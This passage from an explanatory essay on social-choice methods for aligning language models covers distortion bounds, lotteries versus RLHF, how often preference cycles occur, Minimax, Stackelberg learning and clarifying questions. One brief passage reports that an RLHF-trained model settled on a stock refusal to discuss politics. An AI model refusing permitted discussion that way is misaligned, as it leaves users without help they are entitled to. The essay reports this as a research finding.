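None of these arguments accounts for how strongly people prefer one response to another. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses a model in which each person assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1, and the best policy is the one with the highest average utility. The developer sees only people's comparisons between responses, not their utilities. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over all populations. If the distortion is 2, people might get only half the achievable average utility.

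The model assumes that people sometimes choose the response they like less. A person with utilities u picks y over y′ with probability

1 / (1 + e^−η(u(y) − u(y′)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to each person separately. The constant η, which Gölz and colleagues call β, sets how reliably people choose the response with the higher utility. High reliability makes strength of feeling harder to detect, because someone who never errs will pick the better response whether it is slightly or far better.

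The table gives the results for unlimited comparisons, with no penalty for diverging from the reference model. The last column uses η ≈ 4.6, an example from Gölz and colleagues in which a person choosing between a response worth 1 and one worth 0 errs 1% of the time. The RLHF figures in that column come from putting this value into their formulas.

| Method | Distortion for large η | At η ≈ 4.6 |
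|---|---|---|
| Any rule, with one comparison per person | at least about η/2 | at least 2.34 |
| Von Neumann winner | about η/2 | 2.34 |
| RLHF (Borda rule) | at least about η, at most of order η² | between 3.15 and 5.50 |

The lottery's exact figure is (η/2) · (1 + e^−η) / (1 − e^−η), which equals the lower bound that applies to every rule. Halpern and colleagues describe this as a precise sense in which the lottery is optimal. At η ≈ 4.6, the lottery guarantees people at least 43% of the best attainable average.

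### Why the guarantee holds

The proof uses the opponent that seemed out of place before. Let π* be the policy with the highest average utility, which the developer cannot identify, and write U for average utility. No policy beats the lottery, so the lottery wins at least half of its comparisons with π*. The Bradley–Terry curve is S-shaped, but two straight lines bound it closely enough to show that

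win rate of the lottery against π* ≤ 1/2 + η · (U(lottery)/4 − ℓ · U(π*))

Here 1/4 is the curve's slope at its steepest point, and ℓ is its average slope between utility differences of 0 and 1. The left side is at least 1/2, so the bracket cannot be negative. U(π*) is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ) times U(lottery), and the factor 1/(4ℓ) is the lottery's distortion.

The Borda winner does well on average, but it may lose to π* in a head-to-head comparison. The proof for RLHF therefore has to compare both with the average response, which introduces the factor 1/(4ℓ) twice. This is why the upper bound for RLHF is the square of the lottery's.

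An example shows why no rule can do better with one comparison per person. Let η ≈ 4.6, and suppose there are many possible responses. About 10.5% of people value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.05. The special response's average utility is about 0.105, while each of the others averages 0.045. Yet every pairwise comparison comes out 50–50. The 10.5% nearly always vote for the special response, but everyone else votes against it only slightly more often than not, and the two effects cancel. No rule can therefore identify the special response from the data.

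If each person makes two or more comparisons, a rule might find the best response by looking at which votes come from the same person. The lower bound then applies only to rules that give little probability to any response that loses to every other. Gölz and colleagues show that the lottery and RLHF are both such rules.

### Does the guarantee depend on randomizing?

In the population that Gölz and colleagues use to prove RLHF's lower bound, the response with the highest average utility ties with one alternative and beats the other, so always giving that response would be a von Neumann winner. RLHF fails there because it does not select this unbeaten response, which a deterministic rule could do. The gap between RLHF and the lottery therefore does not show that randomizing itself protects people's welfare.

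Gölz and colleagues leave open the distortion of methods other than RLHF, DPO and NLHF. For large η, no deterministic rule can always match the lottery, as another example shows. Let η = 20. Suppose 3% of people value C at 1, A at 0.8 and B at 0; another 1.93% value A at 1 and the other answers at 0; and everyone else values B at 0.0042 and the other answers at 0. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by about 50.5 to 49.5, and a slight adjustment makes the three margins equal.

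A rule that uses only these shares cannot tell the responses apart. Whichever one it picks, there is a population with the same shares in which that response is in B's position, and A's average utility is nearly 11 times B's. The lottery's distortion at η = 20 is only 10. In this population, it gives each response a third of the time, and A's average utility is only about 1.7 times the lottery's. Randomizing can therefore improve the guarantee when there is a cycle. However, an η of 20 is very high, and the example does not show whether randomizing also helps at values near 4.6.

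RLHF's distortion can be worse when training keeps the model close to a reference model, growing exponentially with η. If nearly all comparisons involve one response that the reference model almost never gives, the fitted rewards will mostly reflect those comparisons and may put the two responses that the model can realistically give in the wrong order. Depending on how developers choose the pairs, the distortion may have no upper limit. The NLHF equilibrium keeps its guarantee of about η/2, measured against the best policy that stays equally close to the reference.

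### Known utilities favor a single answer

If the developer knows people's utilities, randomizing cannot improve on the best single response. A lottery's average utility is the weighted average of its responses' utilities, so it cannot exceed the highest of them.

Suppose that everyone in the 45/30/25 example values their favorite answer at 2, their middle answer at 1 and their last at 0. Always giving A yields an average value of 0.45 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.15. Always giving B yields 1.05, and always giving C yields 0.80. The von Neumann winner yields 0.50 × 1.15 + 0.10 × 1.05 + 0.40 × 0.80 = 1.00. The developer would give up 13% of the highest attainable average by randomizing.

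C's 40% share looks especially bad here. If everyone uses the same scale for first, middle and last place, B has a higher average score than C, whatever the middle place is worth. C can be the best answer only if people differ in how much they have at stake.

They may well differ. The next table adds a case in which the 25% group, who rank C first, have ten times as much at stake. If everyone reports their ranking accurately, the comparisons are the same in both cases.

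| Policy | Average utility, equal stakes | Average utility, 25% group has ten times the stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1.15 | 3.40 |
| Always B | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Always C | 0.80 | 5.30 |
| Von Neumann winner | 1.00 | 3.93 |

The lottery achieves 87% of the best possible average in the first case and 74% in the second. Always giving A achieves 100% and 64%, and always giving C achieves 70% and 100%, so the lottery has the best worst case of the three policies. Giving A 46% of the time and C 54% would do better by this measure, achieving about 84% in both cases.

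Uncertainty justifies a lottery only if the developer has no probabilities worth relying on, or cares about the worst case for its own sake. Once the developer assigns probabilities to the possible utilities, the expected result is again a weighted average, and some single response maximizes it. For example, if the developer thinks the two cases equally likely, always giving C has an expected average of 3.05, compared with 2.46 for the lottery.

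Developers can also learn more about people's utilities, and the more they learn, the weaker the case for hedging becomes. According to Halpern and colleagues, one comparison per person cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one that splits evenly into two camps with strong feelings. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of people in the population. Asking people to pick the best of three responses can also reveal nearly everything about these types, and how long someone takes to choose gives some indication of how strongly they feel.

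### Helping the worst-off

A developer might care about how utility is distributed as well as its average. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, study a chatbot that can ask users about their preferences before it answers. Their welfare measure gives adjustable extra weight to people who do badly. They prove that a single deterministic response still suffices, however large that weight is.

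The reason is again linearity. Their measure transforms each person's utility from the answer they actually received, then averages over people and draws. Suppose a favorite answer in the lending example counts for 1.2 instead of 2, so that avoiding last place matters more than getting first place. Always giving A then scores 0.79, always giving B scores 0.81, and always giving C scores 0.60. The best answer changes from A to B, but no lottery scores higher than always giving B.

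Some of the hedging can also happen within a single response. In Park and colleagues' model, where each answer has many separate features, a planner who dislikes inequality may give each user a mix of features that different groups like. For example, a travel plan could include both cheap and expensive activities.

The result changes if the developer looks at each person's expected utility before the draw. With utilities of 2, 1 and 0 again, always giving A leaves the 30% group with 0. Under the 50/10/40 lottery, that group's expected utility is 0.60, the 45% group's is 1.10 and the 25% group's is 1.30. The lottery therefore does much better for the worst-off group, but it lowers the average from 1.15 to 1.00.

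But the von Neumann winner is not the best lottery for the worst-off. Choosing each answer a third of the time would give every group an expected utility of 1, with the same average of 1.00. Concern for the worst-off can thus support a lottery, if a chance of a good answer counts in a person's favor, but with different probabilities from those the majority margins give.

### Near-duplicate answers

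Composition-consistency protects the lottery from exact variants, which everyone ranks next to each other, but language models mostly produce looser paraphrases. Halpern and colleagues note that adding an approximate copy can change the lottery, even if it is arbitrarily close to the original.

The danger is greatest near a tie. Suppose A beats B by 50.1 to 49.9, so the von Neumann winner always gives A. Now add A′, a slight rewording of A, which loses to B by 49.9 to 50.1 but beats A by 51 to 49. The three responses form a cycle, and each one's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The lottery therefore gives B about 83% of the time, and A and A′ about 8% each. Nobody's opinion of B has changed, and A′ does only 0.2 percentage points worse against B than A does. The probabilities would be the same if all the margins were ten times smaller.

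In the 45/30/25 example, a close paraphrase of C would have little effect on A and B, because the margins are much larger than the differences between paraphrases.

RLHF is sensitive even to exact copies, but developers can fix this. Halpern and colleagues describe a version that gives a response less weight when many others are similar to it, so near-duplicates have little effect on the learned rewards. The result depends on how the developer chooses to measure similarity. Still, a developer who mainly wants protection from paraphrases does not need a lottery.

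### Results for subgroups

The lottery's guarantees apply to the population as a whole, but a subgroup may strongly prefer another policy. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for lotteries over language models instead of answers. In one of its examples, English speakers prefer model 1 to model 2, model 1 to model 3, and model 2 to model 3, each by 80 to 20. Spanish speakers have the same preferences, except that they prefer model 3 to model 1 by 80 to 20, so their preferences form a cycle.

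If English speakers make up 49% of the population, the lottery selects models 1 and 3 with a probability of about 49.5% each and model 2 with the remaining 1%. English speakers then prefer model 1 to the lottery by 65 to 35. If they make up 51%, the lottery always selects model 1, and Spanish speakers prefer model 3 to it by 80 to 20. A change of two percentage points in the population therefore shifts the burden from English speakers to Spanish speakers.

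On votes from LMArena, the successor to Chatbot Arena, the standard lottery chose a single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was the strongest overall but did considerably worse with some language groups. Khalaf and colleagues propose a robust lottery, which maximizes the worst result over a range of possible group sizes. In its most cautious form, it spread its probability over four models and raised the win rate in the worst-served group, with a modest loss for the best-served groups. Its theoretical drawback is that robust lotteries over three or more options are not population-consistent.

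The welfare guarantee likewise does not extend to groups within the population, as Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. Their method learns a policy that can give users different lotteries depending on which groups the system knows they belong to. The method is meant to provide a guarantee within each group, even when groups overlap.

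Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, training it on one simulated comparison per person. The average distortion in the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF, where 1 would mean doing as well as the best single lottery for that group. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favorite, the method's distortion in that group approaches 1. But they also prove that the groups have to be informative. When the system's information about users is unrelated to their preferences, no method can improve on the original worst-case bound.

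### Matching the spread of opinion

Some developers may want a chatbot's answers to reflect how opinion is distributed, a goal called preference matching. Suppose people's choices among three responses follow the Bradley–Terry model, with strengths in the ratio 60 to 30 to 10. A policy that matched these preferences would give the responses 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. The von Neumann winner instead always gives the first, since 67% of people prefer it to the second and 86% prefer it to the third.

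To see whether a different game could do better, Shi and colleagues replaced the payoff, normally the share of people who prefer one response to another, with an arbitrary function Ψ of that share. They found that the game always selects a Condorcet winner exactly when Ψ is less than Ψ(50%) for every share below 50% and at least Ψ(50%) for every share above 50%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the response with the highest reward is a Condorcet winner unless there is a tie. Any game that satisfies the condition therefore gives that response every time and cannot match the spread of opinion.

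Giving up the condition does not solve the problem, because the impossibility proof mentioned in the previous section shows that no smooth Ψ can guarantee a match. Developers who want to match opinion can still use methods outside this family of games, such as random dictatorship or PM-RLHF, a training objective that Xiao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for this purpose.

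## How often preference cycles occur

Apart from exact ties, the von Neumann winner randomizes only when no response beats all the others. If that almost never happens, a developer can give people the Condorcet winner without using lotteries. Most of the evidence comes from elections, where cycles are rare. There is less evidence on language models, and much of it measures something other than disagreement between people.

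### Elections and polls

William Gehrlein and Dominique Lepelley reviewed 37 empirical studies from 1955 to 2009. According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, they concluded that Condorcet's paradox "probably is not a widespread phenomenon".

Cycles are also rare in newer counts of political elections. Voters in a ranked-choice election rank the candidates, so researchers can work out the result of every pairwise contest from the ballots. *BallotRank* (2026) finds a Condorcet winner in 536 of 538 such elections in the United States and in 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) describes an exception and mentions only one earlier documented American case, a 2021 city council race in Minneapolis.

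Informal votes have a Condorcet winner less often. *BallotRank* finds one in only 73.6% of 22,309 polls on a free online voting service. The other 26% can include exact ties as well as cycles, so the share with cycles may be much smaller.

*Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers a varied collection of "elections" that includes city rankings and results from Formula 1 and the Tour de France. In 86% of them, one option beats all the others. In another 8%, an option ties with at least one other but loses to none. Always choosing that option is a von Neumann winner, so only the remaining 6% require a lottery. Among the city rankings, 35% require one.

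One reason for such differences is that some sets of options lie along a single dimension and others do not. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged in a line so that each person has a favorite point and likes options less the farther they are from it on either side. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) builds on a result from the 1940s that majority preferences do not cycle when individual preferences are single-peaked. In politics, the left–right spectrum may be a rough line of this kind.

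When three options can be arranged on a line, nobody ranks the middle one last. In the 45/30/25 example, each answer is some group's last choice, so the three can't be arranged on a line. Preferences probably wouldn't cycle among answers that differ only in length or only in caution, but they might among answers that differ in several ways, such as a recommendation, a list of considerations and a set of questions.

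A Condorcet winner is also less likely when there are more options. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* summarizes simulations by Brandt and Seedig (2014) of 15 voters under a spatial model, in which voters and options are points and each voter prefers nearer options. A Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three options but only 59% of the time with fifty. A chatbot can give far more than fifty responses to most prompts, though many would be minor variants of one another.

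Even then, the lottery usually involves few options. Brandt and Seedig found that it gave positive probability to fewer than four options on average, under several assumptions about voters and with up to 30 options available. If that average includes cases with a Condorcet winner, where the lottery always picks the winner, then the lotteries that do randomize involve somewhat more options on average. Random dictatorship gives nearly every option some probability in nearly every election.

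### What happens as responses multiply

Liu and colleagues, who proved that no reward function can represent a cycle, also proved that cycles become almost unavoidable when there are many responses. They consider a panel of at least three labelers who each rank n responses, drawing their rankings independently from a random model. The probability that the panel's majority preferences contain a cycle is at least

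1 − c₁ · e^(−c₂ · n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that do not depend on n. The chance of avoiding a cycle therefore shrinks exponentially as responses are added.

However, a developer learns very little from finding a cycle somewhere among many responses. A hundred responses contain 161,700 sets of three, so if only one set in a thousand formed a cycle, there would still be about 160 cycles. None would matter if there were also a Condorcet winner, as in the earlier example where a fourth response beat all three members of a cycle.

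A second theorem shows that the probability of the panel having a Condorcet winner, which matters for the lottery, also approaches zero, but much more slowly. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this probability falls in proportion to 1/√n with three labelers and 1/n with any fixed even number, where n is the number of responses. With three labelers, going from 100 responses to 400 roughly halves it.

Both theorems depend on how labelers form their rankings. In the Luce model, which Liu and colleagues use, each response has a positive weight w. A labeler picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then picks a second choice from the rest in the same way, and so on. The probability that a labeler ranks y above y′ is then

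w(y) / (w(y) + w(y′))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with rewards equal to ln w, so the population from which the labelers are drawn has no cycles. Its Condorcet winner is the response with the largest weight, unless there is a tie. The theorem's cycles arise because the majority preferences of a small panel can differ from the population's by chance. If the responses stay the same and have different weights, cycles become less likely as the number of labelers grows.

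If all the weights are equal, every ranking is equally likely. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* describes this assumption as highly unrealistic. Under it, cycles remain common as the panel grows, but the margins shrink toward zero. In the population itself, every pair of responses is tied, so any lottery is as good as any other.

The theorems also assume that the weights stay between two fixed positive limits, so each new response has a real chance against the best one. If quality drops off instead, the second theorem's conclusion can fail. Suppose three labelers rank responses that each have half the weight of the one before. The probabilities that each rival beats the first response add up to at most about 41%, however many responses there are. The first response is therefore the Condorcet winner at least 58% of the time.

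If an assistant serves only a five-person team, the panel could include every user, and any cycle in the panel's preferences would be a cycle in the users' preferences. A public chatbot has millions of users but only a few labelers, so a cycle among the labelers may not exist among the users, and the theorems are mainly a reason to be cautious about small panels.

Liu and colleagues also report that, with three responses, about 6% of the ways to divide a population among the six possible rankings produce a cycle, regardless of the panel's size. This figure treats every division as equally likely, so it is useful as a benchmark but does not reliably predict how often cycles occur in practice.

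### Cycles in the verdicts of AI judges

Developers often use a language model instead of human annotators to pick the better of two responses. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested whether such judges are consistent. They had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare three models' answers to instructions from AlpacaEval, a collection of varied user requests. GPT-4-Turbo's judgments were intransitive on 4 to 8% of instructions, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's on 21 to 23%, depending on which three models were compared.

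A judge that flipped a coin for each of the three pairs would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced cycles almost as often. Reversing the order of the two answers changed at least one of its verdicts on more than 96% of instructions.

GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent when the three models were about equally good. Some of its cycles occurred on instructions where the order made no difference, so order was not the only cause. But when Xu and colleagues averaged its verdicts over all instructions, no three of the 20 models they tested formed a cycle. Both judges are now several generations old, and newer ones may be more consistent.

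Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, report a much higher figure, 68% for the judge Qwen2.5-Max, but they measure something different. They count every response in a group whose members are all linked in a loop by wins and ties, and they treat a verdict as a tie if it changes with the order in which the judge sees the responses. If the judge prefers A to B but ties both with C, all three responses count as non-transitive, even though there is no cycle of wins and always giving A would be a von Neumann winner.

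A cycle in one judge's verdicts would normally be a sign of inconsistency. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that a model may instead behave like a population with several consistent rankings. They asked seven open models to compare 50 items in each of four areas, many times over, with different prompt wordings and both orders. If a model had one ranking plus random noise, and it chose x over y 70% of the time and y over z 80% of the time, it should choose x over z at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule more than simulated noise could explain in nearly every case, even with the wording and order held fixed. (A model that chose x over z only 60% of the time would break the rule without forming a cycle.)

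Some violations were true cycles. When GPT-OSS 20B had to decide whom a self-driving car should sacrifice, it chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the models' remaining choices better than a single ranking did.

But the same kind of inconsistency appeared when models compared the populations of American cities. DeepSeek-R1 14B seemed to place Denver third in some of its rankings and 41st in another. Here the model is confused about a fact, so a lottery based on its rankings would only distribute the error across its answers.

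### Cycles from combining criteria

Combining several criteria can produce a cycle even when no people disagree. Gordienko and colleagues give an example from HELM MMLU, a benchmark that records the accuracy, speed and output length of language models in 57 subjects. In formal logic, three models rank as follows:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
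| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Short output | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

If each criterion gets one vote, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4, each by two votes to one. A search over different sets of three criteria found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. A developer could avoid the cycle by deciding how much accuracy is worth giving up for speed and brevity, and scoring each model on that basis.

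The most striking figure for chatbot responses has the same problem. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) compared 20 responses to each prompt and found at least one cycle for 57% of the prompts. The preferences came from five reward models treated as annotators, each trained on one of the qualities that people had rated in the HelpSteer2 dataset: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Simpler and shorter answers counted as better.

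These cycles show that the five qualities conflict, which is different from people disagreeing about which response is better overall. Some cycles may also come from errors in the reward models, which matched the human ratings only 59 to 78% of the time on validation data. Pásztor and colleagues did not report how many prompts lacked a Condorcet winner, which would show how often a lottery applies.

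The preferences also had far fewer cycles than chance would produce. Five random rankings of 20 responses would produce about 79 cycles of three on average, but 43% of the prompts had no cycle of any length, and another third had fewer than ten.

Merging contexts can also create cycles. Suppose some annotators judging the lending question imagine a brother who has lost his job, others one who gambles, and others one who forgets his debts. Their pooled choices could form a cycle even if everyone would agree on the best answer for each brother. A chatbot that knew the brother's situation could then give that answer without a lottery.

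### The missing count for human preferences

None of these studies counts cycles in the choices of several people who judged the same responses to the same prompt. That count would be the best evidence of how often a chatbot should randomize. It requires at least three responses per prompt, because two cannot form a cycle, and many people to compare each pair.

Having several annotators is not enough to measure how often cycles occur if too few pairs are compared. For one of their tasks, Chawla and colleagues took jokes from a dataset in which five people rated each pair. The dataset contains 4,030 jokes, but each appears in only 14 pairs, so hardly any set of three jokes has all three of its pairs rated.

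### How few annotators can create a false cycle

Suppose the population prefers A to B and B to C by 55 to 45, and A to C by 60 to 40. A is the Condorcet winner. A developer who doesn't know this asks a different group of five people about each pair and goes with the majority in each group.

The majority of five agrees with the population 59.3% of the time on each of the two closer pairs and 68.3% of the time on A against C. A false cycle appears if only the verdict on A against C is wrong, or if it is the only one that is right:

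0.593² × 0.317 + 0.407² × 0.683 ≈ 0.22

The developer would therefore see a cycle 22% of the time, even though the population has none. The next table shows the same calculation for other panels and margins. Each column heading gives the population's split on A against B, B against C, and A against C.

| People per pair | 55–45, 55–45, 60–40 | 65–35, 65–35, 78–22 | 80–20, 80–20, 94–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
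| 1 | 24% | 19% | 8% |
| 5 | 22% | 9% | under 1% |
| 25 | 15% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 101 | 4% | under 1% | under 1% |

To show that a cycle is real, a developer has to establish all three majorities, so the closest one determines how many people are needed. In the 45/30/25 example, C beats A by only 55 to 45. A developer would need about 620 judgments of that pair to have an 80% chance of showing that most people prefer C at the usual 5% significance level. For each of the other two pairs, 40 would be enough.

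Searching through many responses makes false cycles more likely. Twenty responses contain 1,140 sets of three, and some will look cyclic by chance even with a fairly large panel. One remedy is to look for cycles in half of the annotators' judgments and test them on the other half.

Adding annotators will not remove cycles that have other causes. The developer can check for an inconsistent judge by repeating each comparison with the responses in the opposite order. The developer can avoid merging criteria or contexts by describing the user's situation in full and asking each person for one overall judgment.

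Sampling error is most likely to create a false cycle when the margins are small, and acting on a false cycle then does little harm. Suppose each of the three pairs splits 3 to 2 and the verdicts form a cycle. The developer's lottery would then give each answer a third of the time. If the true splits are those in the table's first column, people would prefer always getting A to that lottery, but only by 55 to 45.

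## Rules that settle a cycle without a lottery

Even when a cycle is real, a developer can avoid a lottery in two ways. One is to pick a single response by a fixed rule and accept that a majority would prefer another. The other is to remove the need for one response to serve everybody, for instance by asking users what they want.

### The smallest worst defeat

Every response in a cycle loses to another, but some lose by smaller margins. The Minimax rule picks the response whose worst defeat is smallest.

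| Answer | Worst defeat | Margin | Extra supporters needed per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | to C, 55–45 | 0.10 | 11 |
| B | to A, 70–30 | 0.40 | 41 |
| C | to B, 75–25 | 0.50 | 51 |

Minimax therefore picks A. The last column gives the number of new people, all ranking each answer first, needed to make it a Condorcet winner. Holliday and Pacuit (2023), in *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives*, point out that the Minimax choice always needs the fewest additions.

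By the same measure, the best lottery is the von Neumann winner, which ties with its strongest opponent where A loses by 0.10.

With three responses and consistent individual rankings, the gap can't get much bigger. Nobody can agree with all three majorities in a cycle, so the three margins sum to at most 1 and the smallest is at most 1/3, which is a defeat of 67 to 33. The gap can be much larger in longer cycles. If ten equal groups rank ten responses in the same circular order, each starting from a different response, every response loses to the one before it by 90 to 10, while a lottery that gives each response a tenth of the probability ties with all of them.

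Holliday and Pacuit prove that, with two or three options, any rule satisfying certain conditions must choose a Minimax winner. One condition is that a winning option must still win after a new voter arrives who ranks it first. Another protects against spoilers. If x would be the only winner without y, and x beats y head to head, then adding y must not make x lose unless y itself wins. The remaining conditions mostly concern treating all voters alike, treating all options alike, and breaking ties. Several well-known voting rules, including Kemeny and Ranked Pairs, also choose among the Minimax winners when there are three options.

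The theorem covers rules that select winners, so it doesn't directly rule out lotteries. But with the von Neumann winner, adding people who like an answer best can lower that answer's probability. If five people who rank A first, C second and B third join the original 100, A's probability falls from 50% to about 47%.

With four or more responses, Minimax can pick one that loses to every other. Suppose the three groups in the lending example are equal in size, so that A, B and C each lose once by 67 to 33. Now add a response D, which tells the user to lend the money and forget about it. In each group, 45% of people rank D first and 55% rank it last. D loses to each of the others, but only by 55 to 45, so Minimax picks it. The von Neumann winner gives D zero probability. A developer could apply Minimax only within the Smith set, which excludes D, but Holliday and Pacuit note that the rule then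 loses its guarantee about new supporters.

*Split Cycle* (2020) notes that adding variants of one answer can also change the result. If A came in four wordings that beat one another in a cycle by 75 to 25, each wording would have a worst defeat of 0.50, and Minimax would switch to B. Real paraphrases rarely divide people so sharply. Minimax also violates population-consistency, as the earlier two-country example showed.

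### What the Borda rule gives up

The Borda rule, which idealized RLHF follows, also picks A in the example, but the two rules don't always agree. If the groups made up 45%, 43% and 12% of the population, A would still have the narrowest worst defeat, but B would have the highest average win rate (65.5%, against 51% for A), because B beats C by 88 to 12.

Borda never picks a response like D, which loses to every other response, because such a response has an average win rate below 50% and some other response always has a higher one. However, Borda can pass over a Condorcet winner, and it is vulnerable to spoilers, as the color experiment showed. Halpern and colleagues also mention a classic criticism, that Borda favors bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

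In practice, annotators may never compare some of the pairs. Pásztor and colleagues note that the result of RLHF in a cycle can depend on which comparisons the dataset contains. In the lending example, the fitted rewards rank A first if the dataset lacks comparisons of A with C, B first if it lacks A with B, and C first if it lacks B with C. A developer who wants the Borda answer therefore has to make sure that annotators compare every pair equally often.

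### Letting a second policy improve the answer

Pásztor and colleagues propose Stackelberg learning, which trains two policies, a Leader and a Follower. The Leader answers the prompt first, and the Follower then sees the prompt and that answer before giving its own. Training rewards the policy whose answer people would prefer. A single language model can play both roles, with an added instruction to improve the previous answer when it plays the Follower.

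In the example, the Follower's best reply is C after A, A after B, and B after C. People therefore prefer the Leader's answer to the reply 45% of the time if the Leader gives A, 30% if it gives B, and 25% if it gives C. Unlike an opponent in rock-paper-scissors, the Follower sees the Leader's answer before replying, so if the Leader mixed its answers, its score would be a weighted average of these figures and could not exceed 45%. The Leader therefore does best by always giving A.

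That is also the Minimax choice, since both methods score a response by its result against the response that beats it by the widest margin. The Leader is fully deterministic only without the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model, but with a small penalty it would still give A nearly every time.

Pásztor and colleagues object to the Nash lottery because random output can be undesirable where consistency and reliability are critical, or where users need a decisive answer. They don't test whether users mind. Their other argument applies when a user can reject an answer and ask for another. With three equal groups, two independent draws from the Nash lottery include the user's favorite with probability 1 − (2/3)² ≈ 56%. With a Leader and a Follower, the probability is 67%, because the second answer always differs from the first. After three tries, it is 70% for the lottery and 100%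 for the Leader and Follower.

Much of this advantage comes from not repeating an answer. A lottery that excluded answers the user had already rejected would also reach 67% and 100%. With the 45/30/25 shares, the Leader and Follower would give A and then C, which covers 70% of people's favorites. Two independent draws from the 50/10/40 lottery cover about 55%, and two draws without repetition cover 69%. Giving A and then B would cover 75%, so the Follower's reply isn't the best second try by this measure.

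The main experiments started from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and used the five reward models described earlier as the judge. The Leader's answers won 73% of comparisons with the original model, 61% with an RLHF model and 50% with an NLHF model. The Follower's answers won 80%, 66% and 59%, but it required generating a second response. In models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, however, the Leader won only 38% and 36% of comparisons with the NLHF model, and the Follower roughly tied with it.

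Another test compared the best of five answers from each trained model with the best of five from the original model. Stackelberg learning won about 76% of the time and NLHF 72%. RLHF won 59% of the time with a single answer but 34% with five, because the model had settled on a stock refusal to discuss politics. This supports the idea that some variety is useful when users can ask again.

Pásztor and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 9% to 35% for its first answers and to 45% for its second answers. On IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, its score rose from 67% to 72% for first answers but fell to 62% for second answers.

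The Follower improves answers according to a preference model, which may be wrong. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) used a similar pair of policies to search for comparisons on which several preference models disagree. Training the policies produced more cases in which the models' average prediction was the opposite of the true preference, as defined by a synthetic judge.

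When preferences are cyclic, repeatedly replacing an answer with one the majority prefers eventually leads back to an earlier answer, even with a perfect preference model. The method still helps because an individual user can stop at the answer they like. If the system can give only one answer, only the Leader's choice matters, and the result is Minimax.

### Asking the user

If a chatbot could learn which of the three groups a user belongs to, it could give that user's favorite answer without needing a majority to decide.

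Suppose again that a favorite answer is worth 2, a middle answer 1 and a last choice 0. Always giving A yields an average of 1.15. Asking each user one question and then giving them their favorite yields 2 minus the inconvenience of answering, so asking is better as long as that inconvenience is less than 0.85. This is a generous limit, almost as large as the difference between a favorite and a middle answer. The 45% whose favorite is A are still slightly worse off, since they have to answer a question to get the same answer.

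Response C already asks questions about the brother and the earlier loans, and 45% of people rank it last. People might rank a much shorter question quite differently, such as "Would you like a recommendation or the arguments on both sides?"

Park and colleagues modeled a chatbot that can ask users which version of each feature of an answer they prefer, one feature per question, and guesses the rest from what it knows about the population. They then worked out how many questions it should ask. If 90% of users belong to one group, there are few features, and a question burdens the user as much as a wrong guess, the average user does best when the chatbot asks nothing. Users in the minority then have little chance of getting what they want.

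Another test used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi and counted each question as 0.3 times as bad as a wrong guess. Asking four questions gave the highest average welfare. As users who did badly were given more weight, the best number of questions rose to nine and then to all ten.

A less obvious drawback is that people may check the answer less carefully. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. Half answered two clarifying questions before seeing each response. Two of every three responses broke one of the user's stated requirements.

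The people who answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also made fewer requests for changes based on their own preferences (11% of responses, compared with 19% in the other group), which suggests that the questions worked as intended. But they spent less time reviewing each response (55 seconds on average, compared with 81) and accepted more of the faulty responses unchanged (52%, compared with 39%). They accepted a faulty response more often when the fault was in a part of the decision the chatbot had asked about (60%) than when it was elsewhere (43%). The decisions had no real consequences for the participants, and the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of receiving a tailored answer. Still, a chatbot that resolves disagreement by asking should probably check its final answer more carefully.

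Asking the user fails if nobody is there to answer, as when an agent must act overnight. It may also fail if the user doesn't know what kind of help they want, which may be true of someone who asks whether to lend money. Concrete choices can make this easier. In one of Park and colleagues' examples, a traveler who doesn't know her own type can still pick between two places to visit. If the user has no preference even then, the chatbot needs a default, and the population's preferences over defaults may still form a cycle.

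### Showing several answers

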